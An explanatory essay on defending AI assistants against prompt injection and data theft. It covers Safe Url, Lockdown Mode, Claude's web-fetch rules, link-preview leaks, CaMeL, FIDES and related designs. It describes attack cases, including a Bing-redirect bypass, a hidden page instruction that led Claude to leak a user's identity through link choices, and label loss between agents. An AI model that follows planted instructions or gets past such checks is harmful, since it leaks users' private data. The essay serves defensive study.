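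The security company Tenable (2025) found this problem in ChatGPT, whose check on addresses always approved those on Bing's domain. Links in Bing's search results go first to a Bing address, which forwards the visitor to the site. Tenable used such links to get images past the check.

Checking where every redirect leads would help, but OpenAI also objects that people visit far more websites than a short list of domains can cover. A strict list therefore produces frequent warnings about harmless pages, and users learn to dismiss the warnings.

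### How Safe Url works

OpenAI decided to check the exact address instead of the website's reputation. Its system, called Safe Url, works like this:

1. A *crawler*, a program that explores the web by following links, records the public addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. During a conversation, the model tries to open a page or display an image.
3. Before anything contacts the outside server, OpenAI's software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
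4. If the address is there, ChatGPT can load it automatically.
5. If the address is missing, the software either tells the model to try another website or shows the user a warning.

Suppose a planted instruction tells ChatGPT to add the subject of the user's latest email to the end of an attacker's web address and open the result. Nobody had used that address before the model wrote it, so the crawler is very unlikely to have recorded it, and ChatGPT won't load it automatically. An address that the crawler recorded last month came from someone who hadn't seen this conversation, so it almost certainly doesn't contain the email's subject, though it may lead to a malicious page.

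The same reasoning covers many redirects. An address that would send a request through a trusted site to a thief's server, with the user's data attached, is also new. The software doesn't have to check who owns the server or whether the planted instruction sounds convincing.

However, the crawler can't have recorded every harmless address, and may have missed a new page or a private link to a shared file. According to Rehberger, ChatGPT also accepts an address for the rest of a chat if the user has typed it in a message, which should prevent some needless warnings.

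OpenAI promises only to prevent the assistant from "quietly leaking" a user's data through an address it fetches. The page at a permitted address may still contain false information or planted instructions. The assistant can also leak small amounts of information through its choice of which permitted addresses to fetch. Rehberger suggests preventing the assistant from visiting an address more than once in a session, which would make such leaks harder to exploit.

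OpenAI uses the check in several products. In Atlas, its web browser, the check covers bookmarks and the pages that the assistant opens. In Deep Research, a feature that consults many sources to write a long report, it covers searches and page visits. Small programs that ChatGPT creates or runs for a user are instead placed in a sandbox, which detects unexpected connections and asks for the user's consent.

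### From the first report to the 2026 paper

Rehberger reported the image leak to OpenAI in early 2023. The company had no reward programme for security reports then, so he emailed his report. He recalls "little traction or appetite" for a fix.

In December 2023 OpenAI introduced a feature called `url_safe`. Whenever ChatGPT's answer contained a link or image, the chat page sent the address to OpenAI's servers to check whether it was safe. OpenAI didn't explain how the check worked, but Rehberger guessed that it might use Bing's index of the web. Over the following year he found ways past it, some of which he presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2024. OpenAI had also left the check out of its Mac and iPhone apps.

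OpenAI strengthened `url_safe` around August 2025, which stopped the attacks Rehberger had demonstrated. In January 2026, nearly three years after his first report, the company published a paper explaining the design. It resembled his guess, except that OpenAI used its own index. Embrace The Red calls the result "a significant improvement" but says the problem isn't solved.

Publishing the design was a good decision because outsiders, who had spent two years working out what the check did, could now examine the reasoning behind it. A thief can read the paper too, but the protection doesn't depend on keeping the rule secret.

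Rehberger worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of a new feature, as happened with the Mac and iPhone apps. Data can also leave by routes that the check was never built to cover. Four months after the paper appeared, PromptArmor's attack on ChatGPT for Google Sheets used a script to send out a dozen workbooks. The script contacted the attacker's server directly, so a check on the addresses that ChatGPT opens would presumably not have covered the request.

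### The addresses Claude may open

Anthropic restricted exact addresses without an index of the web. When it gave developers a tool for opening web pages in September 2025, it did not let Claude compose the addresses. Willison (2025) tested the Claude chat app and found the same restriction.

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open an address only if it has appeared in a user's message, in search results, in a page Claude has already fetched, or in the output of a tool that the developer runs. If a planted instruction tells Claude to add a secret to an attacker's address, the software refuses to open the resulting address because it appears only in Claude's own output.

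Like Safe Url, this rule relies on the address having existed before the model could put a secret in it, but the two systems check this differently. Claude can open a new or private page as soon as the user pastes its address, even if no crawler has ever found it. But because an address doesn't need to have been public before the conversation began, an attacker can introduce one during it.

Willison noticed a related problem when the tool came out. Many applications paste documents into what the software labels as the user's message, so a stranger may have written some of the addresses attributed to the user. This doesn't defeat the rule by itself, because a stranger who doesn't know the secret can't write an address that contains it, but it gives the stranger some control over which addresses Claude may choose from.

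In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that this control could be enough to leak user data. Claude's chat app was allowed to open links in pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website whose links were designed so that the sequence Claude followed revealed information about the user. The instruction to follow them was disguised as a security procedure for AI assistants, and the site displayed it only to Claude, so a person checking the page would not have seen it.

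Willison (2026) reports that the attack extracted the user's name, home city and employer. These three facts are enough to identify someone. Claude had them because the app remembers details from earlier conversations, so the user didn't need to have connected a mailbox or uploaded a file.

The software enforced its rule correctly, as the browser had in the attack on Bard, but the rule was too permissive because it accepted addresses from a page that the attacker controlled. Anthropic fixed the chat app by stopping Claude from opening links it found in fetched pages. The company did not pay Paul a reward, saying its own staff had already found the problem.

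The fix slows research, since following links from one page to another is a normal way to do it. Claude has to search for the next page or ask the user for its address instead.

Developers who build their own products with Claude must make the choice themselves. Anthropic's November 2026 version of the guide still permits links from fetched pages by default, though a new setting lets developers exclude them. The setting can also exclude particular tools, which matters because a tool that runs Claude's code returns whatever the code prints, including any address Claude wrote. The software now also refuses to open an address that appears to contain a password or access key, unless the user or developer supplied that key.

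Before Paul's attack, Anthropic had warned developers that the rule left some risk. It advised them to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Developers who can't do that can limit the number of pages Claude opens, restrict it to listed domains, or turn the tool off.

### Links that another program opens

An assistant can follow all these rules and still cause a leak by writing a link in a chat message. Slack, Discord and Telegram preview many links, showing the page's title and perhaps a picture. To make the preview, the chat program has to request the page, a step called *unfurling*. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* described this way of leaking a chatbot's data in 2024.

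When link previews are on, a planted instruction can leak private data by getting the assistant to write a link that contains it. The chat program sends the data to the attacker's server when it fetches the preview, which may happen before the user reads the message. The link works like the image in the attack on Bard.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* showed that the problem persisted in February 2026. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can operate through messaging apps, was vulnerable when used through Telegram with the default settings. PromptArmor also set up a website where people could test other combinations of agents and messaging apps.

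The maker of the assistant can't solve this with a content security policy, since the request may come from the chat company's servers instead of a browser. It can turn link previews off if the chat program allows it. OpenClaw has a setting for this on Telegram, and Willison (2024) notes that a program posting to Slack can disable previews for the links in a message. Most users would hardly miss them. Getting someone to change the setting is harder, because the agent's developers may think of previews as the chat company's responsibility, and the chat company designed them for links that people send one another.

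PromptArmor wants chat companies to let people disable previews in a single conversation or channel. An office could then keep previews on for messages between colleagues and turn them off where an assistant posts.

### Asking the user

When Safe Url can't find an address in its records, the user may see a warning, titled "Check this link is safe", that opening the link may share data from the conversation with another site. The warning shows the address and lets the user copy or open the link, so the user has a chance to catch a leak that would otherwise happen in the background.

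The warning works only if the user reads it and can tell what is wrong. Web addresses often contain long strings of letters and numbers, and a stolen document title or account number may look much like the rest. OpenAI says it shows users the information that would be sent, which is much more helpful than asking whether they trust the website.

People also get used to approving things. Someone who has opened 40 harmless links after a warning will probably not study the next one. OpenAI gives this as a reason for its index of public addresses, which lets most ordinary pages load without a warning. People should pay more attention to each warning if they see fewer of them, though OpenAI has not published figures on how often users stop a leak.

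Lan and colleagues go further and argue that asking users to approve every network request isn't practical. Constant approvals would remove much of the benefit of having an assistant work on its own, and most users couldn't judge whether a request labelled as a connection check was genuine. The researchers did not test this on users, but the argument is convincing for a task that involves hundreds of requests. It applies less to a rare action with an obvious meaning, such as sending a file to a new recipient.

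The attacker may also influence the user's decision. Ordinary code displays the warning, so a planted instruction can't change its wording, but the model writes the messages around it. In the 2023 test on Bing Chat, the chatbot gave the supposed journalist a reason to open a link. A user who has just read a plausible explanation from an assistant they trust may approve the request without hesitation.

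### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, a setting that turns off many of the features a thief could use. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations, including businesses, schools and health providers. OpenAI intended it for a small number of people at high risk, such as executives and security staff, and said most users didn't need it. On 4 June the company began extending it to personal and small business accounts.

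OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, sets out what changes:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate images |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online | Off |
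| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | Users can't give it network access |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but can work on files the user uploads |
| Apps on personal and small business accounts | ChatGPT blocks live access and changes to outside services where they conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in centrally managed organisations | Administrators decide which apps and actions to allow |
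| Memory and sharing of conversations | No change |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change to its network access |

Having ChatGPT read stored copies of web pages prevents data theft through browsing more completely than Safe Url does. If a planted instruction makes ChatGPT request a particular page, the request stays on OpenAI's own network instead of reaching the attacker's server, so the attacker can't learn which page ChatGPT requested.

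Willison (2026) welcomed the design because its limits are deterministic. No AI system has to judge whether a request is suspicious, so clever wording in a document can't get around the limits. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined thief. That inference is fair, since OpenAI wouldn't need to offer a stricter mode if the default settings were enough for everybody. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said the mode "is not meant for everyone" but was worth the loss of features for people at higher risk.

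Apps are the largest remaining gap. Organisations may need ChatGPT to work with their customer records or project software, so Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable all their apps. OpenAI advises administrators to allow only apps they trust, and to consider who could see the result of each action. For example, if ChatGPT can write to a page that outsiders can read, a planted instruction could make it put private data there. A read-only app is less likely to leak data itself, but it can supply data for a thief to send out by another route.

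OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode will prevent every theft. It warns that data could still leak through an app, an unforeseen combination of features, or a new technique. The mode also doesn't keep planted instructions out of ChatGPT's context, so instructions in an uploaded file or a stored web page could still make its answer false.

Users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, which is convenient when someone needs a current web page. But a person who habitually turns off the protection whenever a feature is missing may eventually do so in a chat that contains a planted instruction.

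Lockdown Mode doesn't restrict Codex. Developers can let Codex use the internet, limit it to listed domains, and choose which types of request it may make. The settings page now marks internet access with an "Elevated Risk" label, which OpenAI introduced along with Lockdown Mode for features whose network risks the industry has not yet fully addressed. The label explains the danger to the developer but doesn't block any requests.

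## Can an assistant be built so that a planted instruction does no harm?

An assistant that writes email for its user has to be able to send it, so blocking every outward channel would make the assistant useless. A list of approved servers can't distinguish a message the user wanted from one that a planted instruction caused. Several research groups have therefore designed assistants in which ordinary code tracks whose text led to each action. They want the structure of a command to be fixed before any untrusted text arrives, as it is in a parameterised database query.

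### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two language models. The *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees text that a stranger might have written. The *quarantined* model reads that text and has no tools. A *controller*, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the steps are these:

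1. The privileged model asks the controller for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`. It tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller puts the summary on the screen.

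A planted instruction in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which can do nothing except write text. That text must never reach the privileged model, because it could carry the instruction. Willison allowed one exception, when the quarantined model only has to sort a message into one of a few fixed categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it on.

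Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build than an ordinary assistant and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would remove its protection.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found a further problem. Willison (2025) said in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it was new to him. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans this correctly and has the quarantined model find the address. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

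The Dual LLM design protects the choice of actions but not the values that go into them, a gap it shares with parameterised queries.

### CaMeL labels every value

The same researchers built CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to close this gap. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps the two models, but the privileged model now writes out its whole plan as a computer program:

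1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone, in a restricted version of the programming language Python. It knows which tools exist but has not seen anything they return.
2. An *interpreter*, the software that runs the program, carries out each line and calls the tools.
3. The interpreter attaches labels to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the labels record where the value came from and who may read it.
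4. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model. The answer inherits the labels of the text it came from.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a short piece of code that inspects the tool, the values going into it and their labels. The policy allows the call or refuses it, and the system can also ask the user.

Steps 1 and 2 fix the structure of the command, as a database does when it analyses a query before receiving the value. Steps 3 to 5 deal with the false address. An address taken from the meeting notes is labelled as coming from them, so a policy can block sending a document to it, even if the address looks genuine.

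The design may also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning a task, so a small quarantined model running on the user's own computer might be good enough. The company that runs the larger model would then receive the request but not the user's files.

### One request, traced through the labels

Suppose that Dana's company is choosing a supplier. A bidder has shared a proposal with Dana and her colleague Tom. Dana asks her assistant to summarise it and email the summary to Tom. The privileged model writes something like this:

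```
proposal = read_file("Supplier proposal")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise in five points", proposal)
tom = look_up_contact("Tom")
send_email(recipient=tom, body=summary)
```

The company's email policy has two rules. The recipient's address must come from the user or the user's contacts, and every recipient must be allowed to read everything that went into the message. The table shows the labels, including those for an internal budget that Dana may want to use later.

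| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The bidder | The bidder, Dana and Tom |
| Summary | The bidder, through the quarantined model | The bidder, Dana and Tom |
| Tom's address | Dana's contacts | Dana and Tom |
| Budget | The company | Dana and Tom |
| Comparison of the proposal and the budget | The bidder and the company | Dana and Tom |

The bidder drops off the list in the last row under the general rule that a person may read a value made from two sources only if they may read both.

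Now suppose the proposal contains a planted instruction to find the company's salary file and email it to the bidder. The quarantined model reads the instruction and treats it as genuine. But it can't search for files or send email, and the program that can do those things still has the same four lines. None of them opens the salary file, so the theft fails before the policy has to block anything.

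The policy matters when a request gives the document more influence:

| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the summary to Tom | Allow | Dana's contacts supplied the address, and Tom may read the proposal |
| Email the summary to a person named in the proposal | Refuse, or ask Dana | The bidder supplied the address |
| Email the comparison to Tom | Allow | Tom may read both sources |
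| Email the comparison to the bidder | Refuse, or ask Dana | The bidder may not read the budget |

The result in the second row would be the same if the proposal were honest and Dana wanted to write to the person it named, because the interpreter tracks where the address came from, not whether the bidder is trying to cheat.

These two rules still leave a gap. To write the comparison, the quarantined model reads the budget and the planted instruction together. It could put budget figures in an image's address, and Tom's mail program might request that image when he opens the message, as happened with Copilot Cowork. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests treating a link to an unapproved site as a public channel. Under that rule, the policy would refuse the message because the public may not read the budget.

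### How much work still gets done?

Several groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for testing such attacks. CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks but fails at many ordinary tasks.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that this version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL also completed fewer than half of its tasks. Both papers present competing systems, whose developers had little reason to make CaMeL perform well, so these results may understate what it can do.

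Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the effect of CaMeL's policies from the effect of dividing the work between two models. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with the policies turned off, 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded against one model, so dividing the work isn't enough to make these tasks safe. With the policies on, every attack failed, but CaMeL completed only half as many ordinary tasks.

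*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. Ilia Shumailov worked on both this paper and CaMeL. The researchers tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one AI agent delegates work to four others, and they set no policies. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

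CaMeL also costs more to run because it processes more text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured the increase with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo. For the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended assistant.

Planning mistakes account for some of the lost tasks. An ordinary assistant can look at what a tool returns before deciding how to handle it, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write the code in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output to make this workable. Better models make fewer planning mistakes, which probably explains why the strongest ones lost fewer tasks.

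The design suits other tasks poorly. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever is on their to-do list, nobody can write the full program before reading the list. *Kairos* left CaMeL out of its tests of open-ended tasks for this reason. The privileged model may even write a program that undoes the protection. In two of the trials that Garby and colleagues ran without policies, the user asked the assistant to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, which gave control back to whoever had written the file.

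GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL in another test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, but they warn against reading much into that result because the attacks were not adaptive. CaMeL's restriction on which actions can run doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the planted instruction doesn't help the attacker add a new action.

### FIDES and the rule about privileges

Microsoft's researchers took a more flexible approach in a system called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). FIDES uses *information-flow control*, a decades-old method in which software labels data, carries the labels over to anything made from it, and checks them before the data goes anywhere. Each piece of data has an *integrity* label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a *confidentiality* label, which lists who may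 read it.

These labels support two policies. The first lets an assistant take a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision, which limits what planted instructions can do. The second lets it send data only to people who are allowed to read it, which limits the damage if a planted instruction succeeds anyway.

The first policy is close to the rule David C quotes, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it reads. If the assistant has read text from several parties, it should keep only the privileges they all share.

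Costa and colleagues tested a very similar rule on an ordinary assistant running on GPT-4o. The software refused certain actions once untrusted text had entered the context. The table compares this setup with FIDES and with an assistant that had no such checks.

| AgentDojo workplace | Tasks completed with no checks | Ordinary assistant with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
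| Travel agency | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary assistant. With checks, none succeeded against either system, excluding cases the researchers considered harmless or wrongly scored. The simple rule is effective, but it is very restrictive in an office or a bank, where almost every job requires reading something and then acting on it. It did not make the assistant less useful at the travel agency, because the policies there let it use many of the tools after reading untrusted text.

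FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by storing untrusted text in a variable, as the Dual LLM design does. This keeps the text out of the planning model's context, so the model keeps its privileges. But FIDES doesn't hide everything, and it plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first.

FIDES can also reveal a small amount of information to the planning model safely. Suppose a user wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The planning model needs to know whether to continue, so FIDES has the quarantined model answer yes or no, and ordinary code ensures that the answer can't be anything else. A planted instruction in an email might change the answer from no to yes, but a one-word answer can't carry an order to search the mailbox. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date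 and time into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without seeing its contents.

### Giving up the general-purpose assistant

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose assistants built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, and recommend building narrower ones. They argue that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to achieve this, including the Dual LLM design and a generalised form of CaMeL.

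| Pattern | How it works | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its actions before reading anything untrusted | Change the contents of an email the user requested |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
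| Dual LLM | One model plans and a model without tools reads | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading anything untrusted | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer | Affect the first step, but not the wording of the answer |

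The action selector suits a customer service chatbot that only needs to find someone's last order or point them to the right settings page. Map-reduce suits a recruiter with many CVs to screen. If a separate model scores each CV, a candidate who hides an instruction in theirs may still raise their own score but can't lower the other candidates' scores.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out or make changes. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

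Meta applies the rule to an imaginary "Email-Bot" that reads and answers a user's mail. The designer can have it process mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or restrict what it sends. An agent can also change its properties during a session. For example, it might research a subject on the web, then permanently lose its internet connection before it opens the company's internal systems.

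The rule is easy to remember, but it leaves enforcement to the designer, and some ways of satisfying it are much stronger than others. The designer can satisfy it with code that limits Email-Bot to known recipients, or by having the user approve every draft, though Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly.

### What developers can use in 2026

On 20 May 2026 Microsoft announced an experimental version of FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building AI agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a public report containing a planted instruction to read a file of secret keys and post its contents as a comment. The agent may follow the instruction, and it is allowed to open the file. But the file is labelled "private", and the tool for posting comments accepts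 only public material, so the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental label checks to Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that programmers run by typing commands. The labels come from GitHub's connection for AI tools, which can mark material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as private. Programmers have to turn the feature on, and it doesn't yet cover every tool or work with connections from other companies.

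The principle also appears in corporate security advice. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) tells companies to prevent untrusted context "from independently authorizing consequential actions". It recommends enforcing this where the action takes effect, for example in a code repository that rejects unsafe changes whatever the agent proposes.

### Where the labels stop

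A guarantee based on labels holds only as long as the software keeps the labels attached to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL but with no policies set. A user asked the first agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The first agent got the data from a second agent, which had read it from a database containing a planted instruction. The first agent then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages.

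The third agent took that request as the user's instruction, so its privileged model read the planted text as trusted and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Every copy of CaMeL had worked correctly, but the text lost the label marking it as untrusted when one agent passed it to another as an instruction.

The researchers fixed this by giving agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks anything from a tool from entering the instruction channel, and the labels stay attached to the data as it moves. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy for each agent, and zero with the two channels. In the test of professional tasks, the fix lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

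Garby and colleagues found subtler gaps in CaMeL. A program can reveal a secret by not doing something. Suppose a program changes a public note only if a bank balance is below some amount. If the note stays the same, anyone who sees it learns that the balance is at least that much, but CaMeL adds the secret label to the note only when the program changes it. An outsider could exploit this only if the program had the right structure, and in CaMeL the outsider doesn't write the program, but the gap is still a reason to want a proof that the labels work.

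Their own system, LLMbda, has such a proof, and it is computer-checked. It covers every program that can run in the system, including those the model writes. An agent built on LLMbda completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the agent's program had marked text from a file as trusted because the user had asked the agent to follow the file's instructions. The proof covers how the software handles labels but can't establish that a file deserves to be trusted.

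Assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen are even harder to protect, because a planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for everything that might appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write programs with about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

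It stopped planted text from adding new actions, but an attacker could still influence which of the prepared branches ran. For example, the planner might include a step to close any cookie notice. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could then get the assistant to click it and open the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. A policy can't easily prevent it, because a click, unlike an email, has no recipient or contents to check.

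### Who writes the policies, and who approves the exceptions?

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to do this, because he finds such rules hard to get right himself, even after two decades of working on web security.

Existing permissions can supply many of the labels. An email already lists its sender and recipients, and a shared file has a list of people who can open it. Microsoft's software can also fill in some labels automatically, but its Agent Framework treats a tool that the developer forgets to label as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default. It should, because a forgotten label would then cause an unnecessary refusal, which somebody would notice, instead of an unnoticed gap in protection.

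GitHub's labels treat material from private repositories as trusted, which is also risky. If labels depended only on where text is stored, the Jira task planted in the attack on Cursor would have counted as trusted.

Policies also have to allow people to share things on purpose. If the bidder had sent the proposal to Dana alone, Tom wouldn't be on its list of readers, and a strict policy would stop the assistant from sending him the summary she asked for. Microsoft's sample policy for a chat tool lets a message go to new readers if only trusted text influenced the decision to send it, because the user presumably meant to share it. If untrusted text influenced the decision, the software asks first.

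Another practical problem is that CaMeL may detect a violation only at the end of a long task. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before any of it runs and, if the program breaks a rule, has the privileged model correct it. The extension can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before a security team's agent disconnects a computer. It sometimes rejects a safe program because it checks every path the program might take.

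When a policy refuses an action, the system usually asks the user whether to allow it. In 2023 Willison predicted "dialog fatigue", in which people click "OK" as fast as they can, and CaMeL's developers list user fatigue among their system's unsolved problems. Willison mentions that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a fraudulent email while jetlagged.

Microsoft says labels should let the software ask users for approval less often and make each request more useful. The software can skip the request when every recipient is already allowed to read the message's contents, and otherwise it can show what the message would reveal and to whom. This is better than asking users to approve every email, but the number of requests depends on how precise the labels are. In Agent Framework, one untrusted bug report normally makes the rest of the session untrusted, and Microsoft describes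 the current approval requests as coarse. An assistant that reads strangers' messages all day could still ask for approval far too often.

### A false summary still gets through

None of this guarantees that Tom receives an accurate summary. The planted instruction in the bidder's proposal can't reach the salary file, but it can make the quarantined model leave out the price or invent a recommendation from a satisfied customer. No policy blocks the resulting email, because it goes to the right person and he is allowed to read its contents. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the summary blank.

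A false summary can also lead to theft if somebody acts on it. Tom might read that the bidder needs the budget by noon and send it from his own account, where the assistant's policies don't apply. Willison raised a similar problem with the Dual LLM design. An attacker could use planted text to persuade the user to copy private data and paste it into the attacker's website.

The labels can help a little. They record that everything in the summary came from the bidder, and the software could include that fact in the email to Tom. Costa and colleagues also mention a stricter policy, under which the contents of a message must be trusted as well as the decision to send it. That would keep the false summary from reaching Tom, but the assistant could never email him a summary of an outsider's document, which is what Dana asked for.
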